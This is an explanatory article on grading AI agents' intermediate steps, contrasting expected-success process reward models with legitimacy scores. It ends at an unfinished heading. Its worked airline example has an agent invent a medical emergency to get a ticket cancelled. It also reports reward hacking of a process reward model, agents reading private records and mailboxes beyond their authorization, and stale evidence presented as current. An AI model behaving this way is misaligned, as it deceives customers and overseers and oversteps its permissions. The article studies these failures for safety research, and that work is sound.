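# Grading an agent's intermediate actions by expected success or by their own legitimacy

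## What it means to grade an agent's steps

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task through a series of actions and observes the result of each before it chooses the next. In most current agents, a large language model writes text, and the surrounding software carries out part of that text as commands, so that the agent can browse the web, edit and run code, or handle a customer's booking. Developers who want to improve an agent, or to stop it from doing damage, need to tell its good actions from its bad ones. They can grade an action by how likely the task is to succeed once the agent has taken it, or by whether the action itself was valid, honest and permitted, given what the agent knew at the time. The two grades often agree, but they can differ, for example when a lie brings a task closer to completion or an honest check reveals that the task should not go ahead.

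Researchers have drawn related contrasts. In 2022 Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, contrasted judging a system by how well it works in practice with judging whether what it does is "structurally the right thing to do". OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) distinguished feedback on a final answer from feedback on each step of the reasoning. Neither contrast settles how to grade a step, because a grader who looks at every step may still be predicting the final result.

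### Agents, trajectories and rewards

The standard terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, calls the learner and decision-maker the "agent" and everything the agent cannot change at will the "environment". In a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a new state and perhaps a reward. A trajectory is the whole sequence from the first state to the last. A policy, written π, describes how the agent behaves by giving the probability π(a | s) of each available action in each state.

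For a language-model agent the state is, in practice, the history so far. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write a trajectory as

τ = (u, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, o_T, a_T)

where u is the instruction, each o is something the agent observes and each a is something it does. The agent observes only part of its environment. A support agent can read the booking it has looked up, but not the rest of the airline's database.

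A step is a part of an agent's work that a grader can assess separately. It may be a line of reasoning, a message to the user, or a tool call, which is a structured command that runs a function in other software, such as a search for a reservation. The boundaries between steps are a matter of choice, since a single agent turn can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time).

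In the textbook's general scheme, any action may earn a reward. Language-model agents usually receive just one, an outcome reward at the end of the trajectory, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* supports this restraint by arguing that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Anyone who proposes to score intermediate steps has to answer this argument, but the argument depends on the designer not caring how the goal is achieved. That is reasonable in chess, where the program can only make legal moves, but less so for an agent using a company's booking software, which will often accept an action that the company's rules forbid.

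### The credit assignment problem

A chess player who loses after sixty moves can't tell from the result alone which move was to blame. Early researchers on game-playing programs faced the same problem, called credit assignment, which is how to divide the credit or blame for one result among the many decisions that came before it.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem from January 2024 to July 2026 and says it gets worse as runs get longer. A language model may need about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. Agents commonly take 10 to 100 turns on a task, and sometimes more. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Some common training methods give every token of such a run the same credit or blame. Zhang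 considers this crude but workable for short runs. In a long run, dozens of correct actions can receive the same penalty as a single wrong tool call made before them on turn 3.

Human labels give an idea of how often the quality of a step differs from the outcome of the run. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents as correct, neutral or incorrect. On customer-service tasks, 8.0 per cent of the steps in successful runs were incorrect, and 47.3 per cent of the steps in failed runs were correct. On a set of tasks that test the use of software functions, 64.3 per cent of the steps in failed runs were correct. The figures for failed runs may be too low, because the experts also marked as incorrect every later step that depended on a mistake, until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated.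 A trainer who penalises a failed run as a whole therefore penalises many correct steps.

Zhang shows with a small construction that collecting more records of finished runs will not necessarily help. Suppose a fact missing from the records, as random as a coin toss, determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every run succeeds. In the records, both actions then succeed every time. The records would look the same whether the first action always works and the second works half the time, or the reverse. No analysis of the records can distinguish these two cases. An experimenter could do so by restoring the same situation, taking each action in turn, letting the agent continue under the same conditions, and comparing the results.

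### State value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has exact names for the quantities in that comparison. Let R be the outcome reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The state value V(s) is the average of R over all the ways in which the task could continue from state s, if the agent keeps to its policy π:

V(s) = E[R | s]

The action value Q(s, a) also fixes the next action. It is the average of R if the agent takes action a in state s and only then goes back to following π:

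Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]

Since R can only be 1 or 0, these averages are probabilities of success. If V(s) is 0.6, an agent that goes on from s in its usual way completes the task six times in ten. (The textbook's definitions are more general and cover rewards that arrive along the way, with later ones counting for less if the designer wishes.) The two quantities are linked, because the value of a state is the average of the action values there, each weighted by how often the policy picks that action:

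V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much the agent's chance of success changes when it takes that action instead of choosing from its usual mixture of actions. A positive advantage means the action raises that chance.

Xi and colleagues use the special case where the environment responds to each action in a fixed way and gives no reward until the end. The value of the agent's current state then equals the action value, Q, of the step that led there. The advantage of a step is therefore its action value minus that of the previous step, so a grader with a good estimate of Q can measure progress from one step to the next. A step that makes progress in this sense may seem to take the agent away from its target. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to comment on a web page, but which must first leave the page to log in.

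All of these quantities depend on the agent's policy. A difficult opening may have a high action value for a strong agent and a low one for a weak agent that will mishandle the later steps. They also depend on the reward. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, treats rewards as primary and values as predictions of them. If the reward depends only on the final result, a dishonest step can lower Q only by making a good result less likely.

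In practice nobody knows V and Q exactly. The most direct way to estimate them, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to complete the task several times from the same step and count the successes.

### What a step score is for

Grading steps by hand is slow and expensive, so developers train models to do it. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a trajectory, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final result. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design, in which the PRM reads the task and the steps so far and returns a number between 0 and 1.

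That number has no settled meaning. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge whether a step is correct, and note that other researchers use the term "process reward model" for models that estimate the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. A score of 0.9 may thus mean that the step is very probably sound, or that the agent will very probably succeed from here. Xi and colleagues deliberately estimate the probability of success because, in their view, an agent's actions have no clear-cut correctness, unlike the steps of a mathematical argument. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often press "back" and lose nothing. This argument is persuasive for web navigation, but less so for an email to a customer, which the agent cannot take back.

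Step scores have three main uses. One is training, where the score serves as a reward that makes the agent take well-graded steps more often. *PRO-CUA* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before the agent carries out a proposed action, a PRM checks whether the action has a visible target, avoids repetition and advances the task, then returns a reward of 1 or 0. The agent can therefore learn even from runs that fail.

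Another use is choosing among candidates while the agent is working. In best-of-N selection, the agent produces N complete trajectories and keeps the one with the highest score. In beam search, it proposes several next steps at each point and continues only from those with the highest scores. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for graders of tool-using agents, stresses that such a search depends on accurate step scores in long tasks, because a single result at the end gives too little guidance. Using their widest beam search and a three-billion-parameter model, Xi and colleagues scored 76.0 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with their PRM and 57.0 with an outcome reward model. The gap was smaller on BabyAI, a simple game, where the scores were 89.8 and 83.7.

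Finally, a step score can be used for monitoring, to decide whether an action in a live system should go ahead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, auto mode uses a classifier to check each tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists mass file deletion, leaks of sensitive data and malicious code execution among the things the classifier checks for. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. These checks concern the damage a call might do, so a call gets no credit for finishing the user's task sooner.

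The same scoring error has different consequences in each use. *PRO-CUA* cites this difference to argue for training, where a mistaken grade is one among many, whereas in best-of-N selection a single wrong preference can determine what the agent does. A monitor carries the same risk as selection, because one mistake can let through an action that should have been blocked, and that action may be irreversible.

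### A request to cancel a ticket

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The case is invented, but *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on similar rules. Its airline lets customers cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it. After that, holders of economy tickets may cancel only if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if they bought insurance and have a health or weather reason. The agent must ask for the reason and make sure the conditions hold, because the booking software does not verify them. If a request is beyond the agent's powers, the agent should transfer the customer to a human.

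In the invented case, the agent succeeds if the ticket is cancelled by the end of the conversation, and nothing else counts. This test is cruder than the one used by Yao and colleagues, who specify for each task the one final database state that the rules allow, so a forbidden cancellation would fail. Even they acknowledge that a full reward may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a good performance, since an agent can reach that state without asking the customer to confirm the change, even though the rules require it to ask.

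The agent has read the customer's request but has not yet looked anything up. It might take any of four steps next, labelled A to D. The same agent completes the conversation eight times after each one, and the share of successes is the estimate of that step's Q.

| Next step | Proper? | Successes out of 8 | Estimated Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Check the customer's identity and whether the ticket is eligible for cancellation | Yes | 4 | 0.5 |
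| B. Enter a medical emergency that the customer never mentioned | No | 7 | 0.875 |
| C. Explain the rule and refer the customer to a human | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| D. Try a guessed booking code | No | 1 | 0.125 |

The outcome of Step A depends on whether the ticket falls under an exception. Step B supplies an excuse that the software will accept. Step C always fails the test, because the agent's part ends with the referral and the ticket still stands. Step D usually achieves nothing and could open a stranger's booking.

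If the agent picks each of the four actions equally often, V is the average of the last column, 0.375, and the advantages are +0.125 for A, +0.5 for B, −0.375 for C and −0.25 for D. The advantages depend on how the agent usually acts. If the agent always picked B at this point and behaved as before afterward, V would be 0.875 and the advantage of A would be −0.375. The identity check would then be graded as a setback, although neither the check nor its consequences had changed.

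By expected success, the order is B, A, D, C, with the invented emergency first and the guessed code ahead of the truthful referral. Should B score higher than A, and should C count as a mistake even though the agent breaks no rule and misleads nobody?

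## Scoring a step by its expected success

A grader that considers only expected success must score the invented emergency higher than the identity check and count the truthful referral as a mistake. Developers still use such graders, largely because a computer can produce the grades without anyone reading the steps.

### Labelling a step by finishing the task

To label a step, a program gives the trajectory up to and including that step to a model called the completer. The completer tries to finish the task K times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The program checks each result against the known answer and counts the successes, m. A soft label is the proportion m/K, the Monte Carlo estimate of the step's action value Q. A hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Developers then train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the labels, so that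 it can score new steps on tasks without known answers.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to mathematics problems, rating each reasoning step by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. To estimate this likelihood, the researchers had a seven-billion-parameter model try to finish the solution eight times from each step. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

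A step's expected-success label describes all the work up to that point, not only the step itself. In an example from *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), a model has to work out 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. It writes 153,770 for 3x, which is 100 too low, then correctly gives 181,436 for 2y, and adds the two. The labelling program cuts the answer after each line and obtains ten completions from there. If the completing model reuses the wrong value of 3x without correcting it, it will get the total wrong every time, so the second line will get a label of 0 even though its own arithmetic is right.

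In the ticket example, K is 8 and the soft labels are the estimates of Q already given. The hard labels are 1 for the identity check (A), the invented emergency (B) and the guessed booking code (D), even though the guess could open a stranger's booking. Only the truthful referral (C) is labeled 0.

The result of eight completions also depends partly on luck. If the true Q of the guess is 0.125, all eight will fail about one time in three (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34), and the hard label will be 0. More completions make soft labels more accurate but hard labels more lenient. A step from which one attempt in twenty succeeds has a 19 per cent chance of passing with four completions, 34 per cent with eight and 96 per cent with 64. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand for comparison. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were right for 86 per cent of the steps at K = 4, but accuracy fell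 as K rose, which they attributed to false positives. They still trained on hard labels because these were more convenient and soft labels did not produce a noticeably better PRM.

Completing the task K times from every step takes a lot of compute. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce it with an algorithm named OmegaPRM, which finds the first mistake in a failed solution by repeated halving. The algorithm splits the solution in the middle and completes it several times from there. If any completion succeeds, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half; otherwise it moves to the first half. In their example, a quarter of the completions succeed after step 4, half after step 6 and none after step 7, so step 7 is the first mistake. A 64-step solution needs completions from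 about six points instead of 64. The algorithm also stores the completions in a tree and gives priority to searching those that went wrong after a promising start, because Luo and colleagues expect a PRM to learn the most from such mistakes. They collected over 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

Halving works if success is possible up to the first mistake and impossible after it. This is roughly true in mathematics, where a wrong line usually makes the lines after it wrong too. But an agent can often recover from a mistake, and an improper step may not lower its chance of success at all. In the ticket example, the search would identify the referral as the first mistake, never the invented emergency.

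### How the completer changes the label

A Monte Carlo label depends on the completer because Q depends on the policy that continues after the step. Suppose two other completers take over after the same four steps. One is weak and loses track of long conversations. The other is strong enough to recover from a wrong booking code, and it invents its own excuse if the ticket turns out to be ineligible.

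| Next step | Weak completer | Original completer | Strong completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and eligibility check | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| B. Invented emergency | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| C. Truthful referral | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| D. Guessed booking code | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

With the weak completer, the identity check gets a hard label of 0 because this completer can't use what the check revealed. With the strong one, checking, lying and guessing all get the highest label, even though the steps are the same in every column. The labels also depend on whether the completer will lie. If the strong completer refused to invent excuses, the label for A would drop to the share of tickets that really qualify for cancellation.

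In mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced labels closer to human labels. A completer did markedly worse when they removed the questions under test from its training data, and they concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. The labels therefore partly reflect how familiar the completer is with the problem.

### From mathematics to agents

A half-finished solution to a mathematics problem is only text, so a program can copy it and continue from it any number of times. To continue an agent's run, the program must also restore the agent's surroundings, such as web pages and databases. This can be slow, and it is impossible once the agent has sent a real email. The number of completions is also a problem. Runs in the software-repair set-up mentioned earlier average 64 turns, so eight completions after each turn would mean 512 partial runs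 for one trajectory.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids cutting altogether. The agent attempts each task many times from the start, and the program groups the runs that pass through the same state and take the same action there. The training target for that step is the group's average result:

Q̂(s, a) = average of γⁿR over all runs through (s, a)

Here n is the number of steps left, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, which can make quick successes count for more than slow ones. The estimate is more reliable when more runs pass through the same step. Because the state contains the whole history, fewer runs share later steps, and when only one run passes through a step, the target is that run's result.

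The PRM learns these targets, the agent learns to choose actions that the PRM scores highly, and the cycle repeats with new runs. Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Over three cycles, a three-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 64.9 per cent to 73.9, 85.8 and then 88.1 per cent.

In the same experiments, the predicted chance of success diverged from the real one. With a PRM trained on 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate reached 82 per cent and then fell to 70 per cent, while its average PRM score kept rising. Choudhury calls this reward hacking, the general term for earning a high score through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. Here the agent had found actions that the PRM overrated. An ensemble of PRMs did not reveal the problem, because all their scores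 rose together.

Xi and colleagues, whose method is also named AgentPRM, call the action value of a step its "promise" and the change from the step before its "progress". They train one model on both, by adding the error in predicted progress, multiplied by a weight, to the error in predicted promise. They also replace Monte Carlo labels with temporal-difference estimates, which compare successive predictions of the PRM itself:

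δₜ = rₜ + γQ(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The temporal-difference (TD) error at step t is the reward received at that step, if any, plus the change in the PRM's prediction. A weighted sum of the TD errors over the rest of the run estimates the step's advantage, and adding the previous prediction gives a new target for Q. A single run thus yields labels for all its steps without extra completions. However, errors in the PRM's current predictions carry over into the new labels, whereas a Monte Carlo label depends only on how the completions turned out.

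Predicting progress as well as promise made a large difference on WebShop. With beam search, Xi and colleagues' PRM scored 76.0, while one that predicts promise alone scored 54.5. On BabyAI the two were almost equal, at 89.8 and 89.1.

### Measuring progress with a second policy

In a beam search, it can be more useful to score a step by its advantage, the change it makes to the chance of success, than by Q, the chance of success after the step. Suppose the search has room for only one more partial solution. One candidate step has just lowered the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another has just raised it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by Q selects the first step, even though it did harm. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use a similar case to argue that a step score should measure the advantage, so that a good step does not get a low score because of a poor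 starting point.

They add that the advantage should come from a different policy than the one in training. Standard training methods already work out, from the outcome rewards alone, how each step changes the agent's own chance of success. Adding the agent's own advantages therefore repeats a signal that is already there. Setlur and colleagues instead take the advantages of a separate "prover" policy, μ, and give each step the combined score

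Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

where π is the policy in training and α sets the weight of the prover's verdict.

A prover's advantages are close to zero if it is too weak to succeed from any point or so strong that it succeeds from every point. One way to adjust its strength is to let it make K attempts from each point and count any success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. In the ticket example, the original agent's chances are 0.5 after the identity check and 0.125 after the guessed code, a gap of 0.375. With four attempts, the chances become 0.94 and 0.41, and the gap widens to 0.52. With 32 attempts, they are 1.00 and 0.99, and the gap shrinks to 0.01.

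The experiments, on mathematics problems, followed this pattern. For a two-billion-parameter model, a prover with four attempts guided the search better than provers with two or 32. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, a nine-billion-parameter prover did better than a 27-billion-parameter one. Setlur and colleagues also prove, for an idealised training method, that the guaranteed improvement grows with the variation in the prover's advantages across the actions that π might take, and shrinks if the actions rank very differently for the prover than for π. Training with the combined score reached the same accuracy as training with outcome rewards alone using roughly a sixth of the data, and final accuracy was more than 7 per cent higher.

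Raw Q values from a strong prover did much worse. Models trained on them learned to rephrase the question over and over and never solved it. A strong prover can still succeed after any number of restatements, so each restatement kept a high Q value.

Setlur and colleagues argue that step scores should not mainly measure correctness, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to the right answer. This is hard to dispute when the steps are only written reasoning, since a wrong line harms nobody. The argument is weaker for an agent whose wrong steps change bookings or reach customers.

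### Why step scores of this kind cannot make a winning lie lose

Rewarding a learner for intermediate steps, an old technique called reward shaping, can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that rides a bicycle to a goal. The agent loses one point for each move, and the designer adds a bonus of three for a move in the right direction. Riding forward and back then earns a net point, and the agent can repeat this forever. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles near its starting point.

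Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that is safe from this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and pays the agent the difference in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take γ = 1 for simplicity, and let a trajectory run from s₀ to a final state s_T. The shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

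The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes. The theorem requires the potential to be 0 at the end of every trajectory, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every trajectory from the same start. If J(π) is the average outcome reward of policy π, its average reward with shaping is J(π) − Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore subtracts the same constant from every policy's average and doesn't change their ranking.

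Expected success can serve as the potential because V gives one number for each state. V is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. Although it is therefore not 0 at every ending, the differences add up to R − V(s₀), which ranks policies exactly as R does. In the ticket example, V(s₀) is 0.375, and the possible routes earn the following.

| Route | First step | Later steps together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
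| Invented emergency, ticket cancelled | +0.5 | +0.125 | +0.625 |
| Identity check, ticket cancelled | +0.125 | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Identity check, ticket not cancelled | +0.125 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Truthful referral | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |

The agent receives 0.625 for every success and loses 0.375 for every failure, regardless of how it got there. The invented emergency succeeds seven times in eight and the identity check four times in eight, so an agent that always lies averages 0.5 and one that always checks averages 0.125. Scoring steps by their expected success can help the agent discover sooner that lying works, but it can't make lying score worse than checking.

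A penalty of more than 0.375 for inventing the emergency would lower that lie's average reward from 0.875 to below 0.5, and the identity check would then score higher. No potential can produce such a penalty. Suppose an honest route and a dishonest route both lead from state S to state E, and only the lie is penalized, by 1. The penalties add up to −1 on the dishonest route and 0 on the honest one, but differences in potential would add up to Φ(E) − Φ(S) on both. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the same condition for loops, where the shaping rewards must sum to zero if there is no discounting. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) compares potential shaping to a gradient in physics. Two hikers who climb from the same valley to the same summit gain the same height, even if they take different paths.

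A language-model agent's state contains its whole history, so the two routes end in different states, one with a lie in its history and one without. The designer still can't give the ending with the lie a lower potential because of the lie, since the theorem requires all endings to have the same potential, and V lets them differ only in whether the task succeeded. Under either condition, added reward would have to cancel any penalty for the lie before the run ended.

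This invariance protects a designer who trusts the outcome reward, because it keeps the bicycle from circling. It becomes a limitation when the outcome test doesn't measure something the designer cares about.

### Which scores the argument covers

The argument applies to advantages, under any policy, when the agent's reward is their sum over the trajectory. If the environment responds to each action in a fixed way, the advantages are exactly differences in V. If it responds at random, a single trajectory also contains good or bad luck, but the luck averages out. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that for any two policies π and μ

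J_A(π) = J(π) − J(μ)

where J_A(π) is the average total that π earns if its rewards are the advantages under μ. The last term does not depend on π, so maximising the advantages of any prover, skilled or unskilled, leads to the same best policy as maximising the outcome.

Raw action values behave differently when summed over the steps. Jia and colleagues give an example with three states. From the start, the agent can move to state b or state c, and neither move earns a reward. The best action earns 1 in b and 2/3 in c, so the better route goes through b. The reference policy μ does worse in both states, earning 0 in b and 1/2 in c, so under μ the move to b has a Q of 0 and the move to c has a Q of 1/2.

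| Route | True reward | Sum of Q under μ | Sum of advantages under μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q goes through c and loses a third of a point, whereas an agent that maximises the sum of advantages takes the right path. Summing hard labels is no safer, because each step that passes adds 1, so a long run can earn more than a short one. Rewarding raw values can therefore change which policy is best, but that change is unrelated to whether a step was honest.

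Raw values don't cause this problem if the agent only uses them to choose between actions in the same state. V(s) is then the same for all the candidates, so ranking them by Q or by advantage gives the same order. Choudhury trains the agent this way.

The combined score of Setlur and colleagues falls outside the strict guarantee. It adds the prover's advantage on the current step to that step's score, but leaves out the prover's advantages on later steps. With a large α, the agent therefore learns to do what would help the prover. Choudhury uses a similar mixture and notes that the method becomes a form of imitation learning when all the weight is on the reference policy's advantage. The agent may learn a different policy under these mixtures, but each score still depends on the chance of success, either the agent's or another policy's. An invented emergency that gets the ticket cancelled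 will usually improve the prover's chances too.

Errors in the PRM matter less if the agent's reward is the difference between successive predictions, because any function of the state, even a wrong one, can serve as a potential as long as the real result replaces the prediction at the end. A model that predicts advantages directly lacks this protection. For that case, Jia and colleagues bound the loss by a quantity that grows with the length of the task, the model's error, and how rarely its training data covered the actions the agent now takes.

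### What step scores are still for

One advantage of scoring by expected success is that nobody has to read the steps. If a program can check a task's result, a developer with enough computing power can label millions of steps and recompute the labels when the agent improves. The scores also measure progress toward the developer's goal, so a clumsy or unusual step that leads to success isn't penalized for looking wrong. Finally, the scores can speed up learning by identifying the steps in a failed run that made success more likely.

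Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for some classical learning algorithms, this help amounts to a head start. A learner that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential added to its initial estimates of Q.

How much the head start should be worth is a matter for theory as well as experiment. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues compares two learners that study a fixed collection of finished runs. One sees the reward for each step (process supervision), and the other sees only the total (outcome supervision). The second learner can look for step rewards that add up to the totals it has seen, and then use them as if it had observed them. For a task of H steps and a collection of N runs, the error in its estimate of a policy's average reward is at most of the order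 of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / N)

Here |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state to how often the same pair appears in the collected runs.

Surprisingly, coverage of single actions is enough. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, earlier choices do not affect later states, and a collection of runs chose actions at random. A particular sequence of 20 actions appears about once in a million runs, but each single action appears in half of them, so C is only 2. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner that sees only totals does not need examples of the whole sequence, and that outcome supervision is therefore statistically no harder than process supervision, up to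 polynomial factors in H. The number of runs needed may grow by some power of the task's length, but not exponentially.

A factor that is a power of the length can still mean a lot of data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for models that check chains of reasoning, process supervision reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n for a chain of n steps, or 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The two results are compatible because n/ln n grows more slowly than n.

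The theorem of Jia and colleagues assumes that the runs come from one fixed policy and are complete before learning starts, that the true reward function is among those under consideration, and that C is not too large. The last assumption is doubtful for language models. When the state contains everything written so far, the last state of a run contains the whole run, so coverage of single actions becomes coverage of complete trajectories. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for a training method that treats each token as an action. The guarantee may therefore be weak for long agent runs, and step scores may save more than the theorem implies.

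The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward, so process supervision here means a more detailed view of the same reward. If a company objects to invented emergencies but its outcome test only checks whether the ticket was cancelled, the total doesn't include the objection. No number of finished runs will reveal it, and Monte Carlo labels don't help because they are computed from the same test results.

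Value-style scores speed up learning and guide a search while the agent is working. On a hard task, they can determine whether the agent learns at all, because an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from an outcome reward. But they don't identify improper steps, which requires a stricter test of the outcome or a grader that examines the step itself.

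## Scoring a step by its own legitimacy

A grader that examines the step itself needs a standard that makes no reference to how the task ends. A legitimacy score records whether a step was valid, honest and permitted, given what the agent knew when it took it. In symbols, the score is

L(h, a, c)

where h is the history the agent has seen, a is the step, and c is the context, meaning the rules and permissions in force. In the simplest version, L is 1 if the step passes on every count and 0 otherwise. An action value Q also depends on the policy that continues after the step and on the reward at the end. Neither appears in L.

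### Validity, permission and honesty

A step is valid if its conclusion follows from what the agent had to go on. In the earlier arithmetic example, the final addition is valid even though the wrong value of 3x makes the total wrong. Graders differ in how they treat such steps. Gadetsky and colleagues label only the position of the first error, because what counts as "correct" can become ambiguous in later steps. Agents can also make invalid inferences about rules. Under the airline rules described earlier, insurance counts only together with a health or weather reason, so an agent reasons invalidly if it concludes that a ticket qualifies just because the customer has insurance.

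Permission depends on the rules and on what the user has authorized. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, describe an agent's authorization as a boundary

B = (D, T, S, H)

where D is the data it may access, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task and H the period for which it may go on acting. Each action receives a 1 if it crosses the boundary and a 0 if it does not. In their example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record. One agent writes the email from that record. Another looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. Nobody has attacked or tricked the second agent, and its email may well be better, but it has gone beyond the data that the task authorizes.

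Honesty concerns what the agent says or records about what it has seen and done. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes a workflow in which an agent revises a piece of work and must publish evidence that the current version is valid. The software also lets the agent select an archived report on an older version. That report may be genuine, but an agent that presents it as evidence for the current version misinforms everyone who relies on it.

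Some steps fail for more than one reason. For example, an agent may ask a customer to confirm a change and make it in the same turn, before the customer can answer. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) treats this as a violation if the action needed the information or authorization that the agent had just requested. The agent's claim that the customer agreed does not count as agreement.

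### A test that changes only the future

A score that measures legitimacy should stay the same when the step, the rules and the agent's information are held fixed and only what happens afterward changes. If the airline's software crashes after the agent enters the invented emergency, the ticket is not cancelled, but the agent has still lied. A Monte Carlo label fails this test because it changes with the completer that takes over.

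A trained PRM usually reads only the trajectory up to the step, so its output cannot change with later events, even if it learned to predict success. The test therefore applies to the labels the PRM learns from, or more generally to whatever determines whether its score is correct. Repeated failures can show that a prediction of success was too high, but they don't affect whether a statement the agent made was a lie.

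Reviewers can enforce the test by judging steps without knowing the outcome. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* used a language model to judge tool calls based on the company's policy, the tool descriptions, the preceding history and the agent's current output. The model did not see later feedback or whether the task succeeded. A human reviewed 120 of the calls, also without the outcomes, and agreed with the model on 118. The reviewers were looking for a fairly specific kind of violation, so agreement may be lower on vaguer rules.

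Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A careful forecast of success based on the agent's own information also passes, because that information stays fixed. A forecast and a legitimacy score differ when something else changes. Suppose the agent enters a medical emergency in the booking software, as in step B of the ticket example.

| What changes | Expected success | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
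| A weaker completer takes over after the entry | Falls from 7 in 8 to 3 in 8 | Still improper |
| The agent has learned that the software now rejects most medical excuses | Falls | Still improper |
| The customer has reported an emergency, and the agent has confirmed the insurance | May stay the same | Becomes proper |

### What legitimacy leaves out

A step can be legitimate but useless. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, uses a judge whose instructions separate legitimacy from usefulness. The judge must flag an action that the rules forbid or that skips a required authentication, status check or confirmation. It must not flag a poor choice of tool unless that choice also breaks a rule. An agent that looks up the same booking five times wastes effort but does nothing improper. The process reward model in *PRO-CUA* grades each step separately, but it rewards actions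 for avoiding repetition and advancing the task, so by this standard it does not measure legitimacy.

A step's legitimacy also doesn't depend on how much effort it takes. Cao and colleagues built their test tasks so that the permitted route takes work and the forbidden shortcut is tempting. But skipping work makes a step less legitimate only when the rules require that work, as they do with the eligibility check for a ticket.

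An agent can also get a perfect legitimacy score by doing nothing. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) therefore measures safe completion, which requires an agent both to finish the task and to comply with policy. Cao and colleagues score success and violations separately. They remove forbidden actions from the record before a language model judges whether the agent completed the task, so that the judge gives no credit for what those actions gained. They treat authorization as a hard constraint, so no amount of task success can offset a violation.

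### Difficult cases

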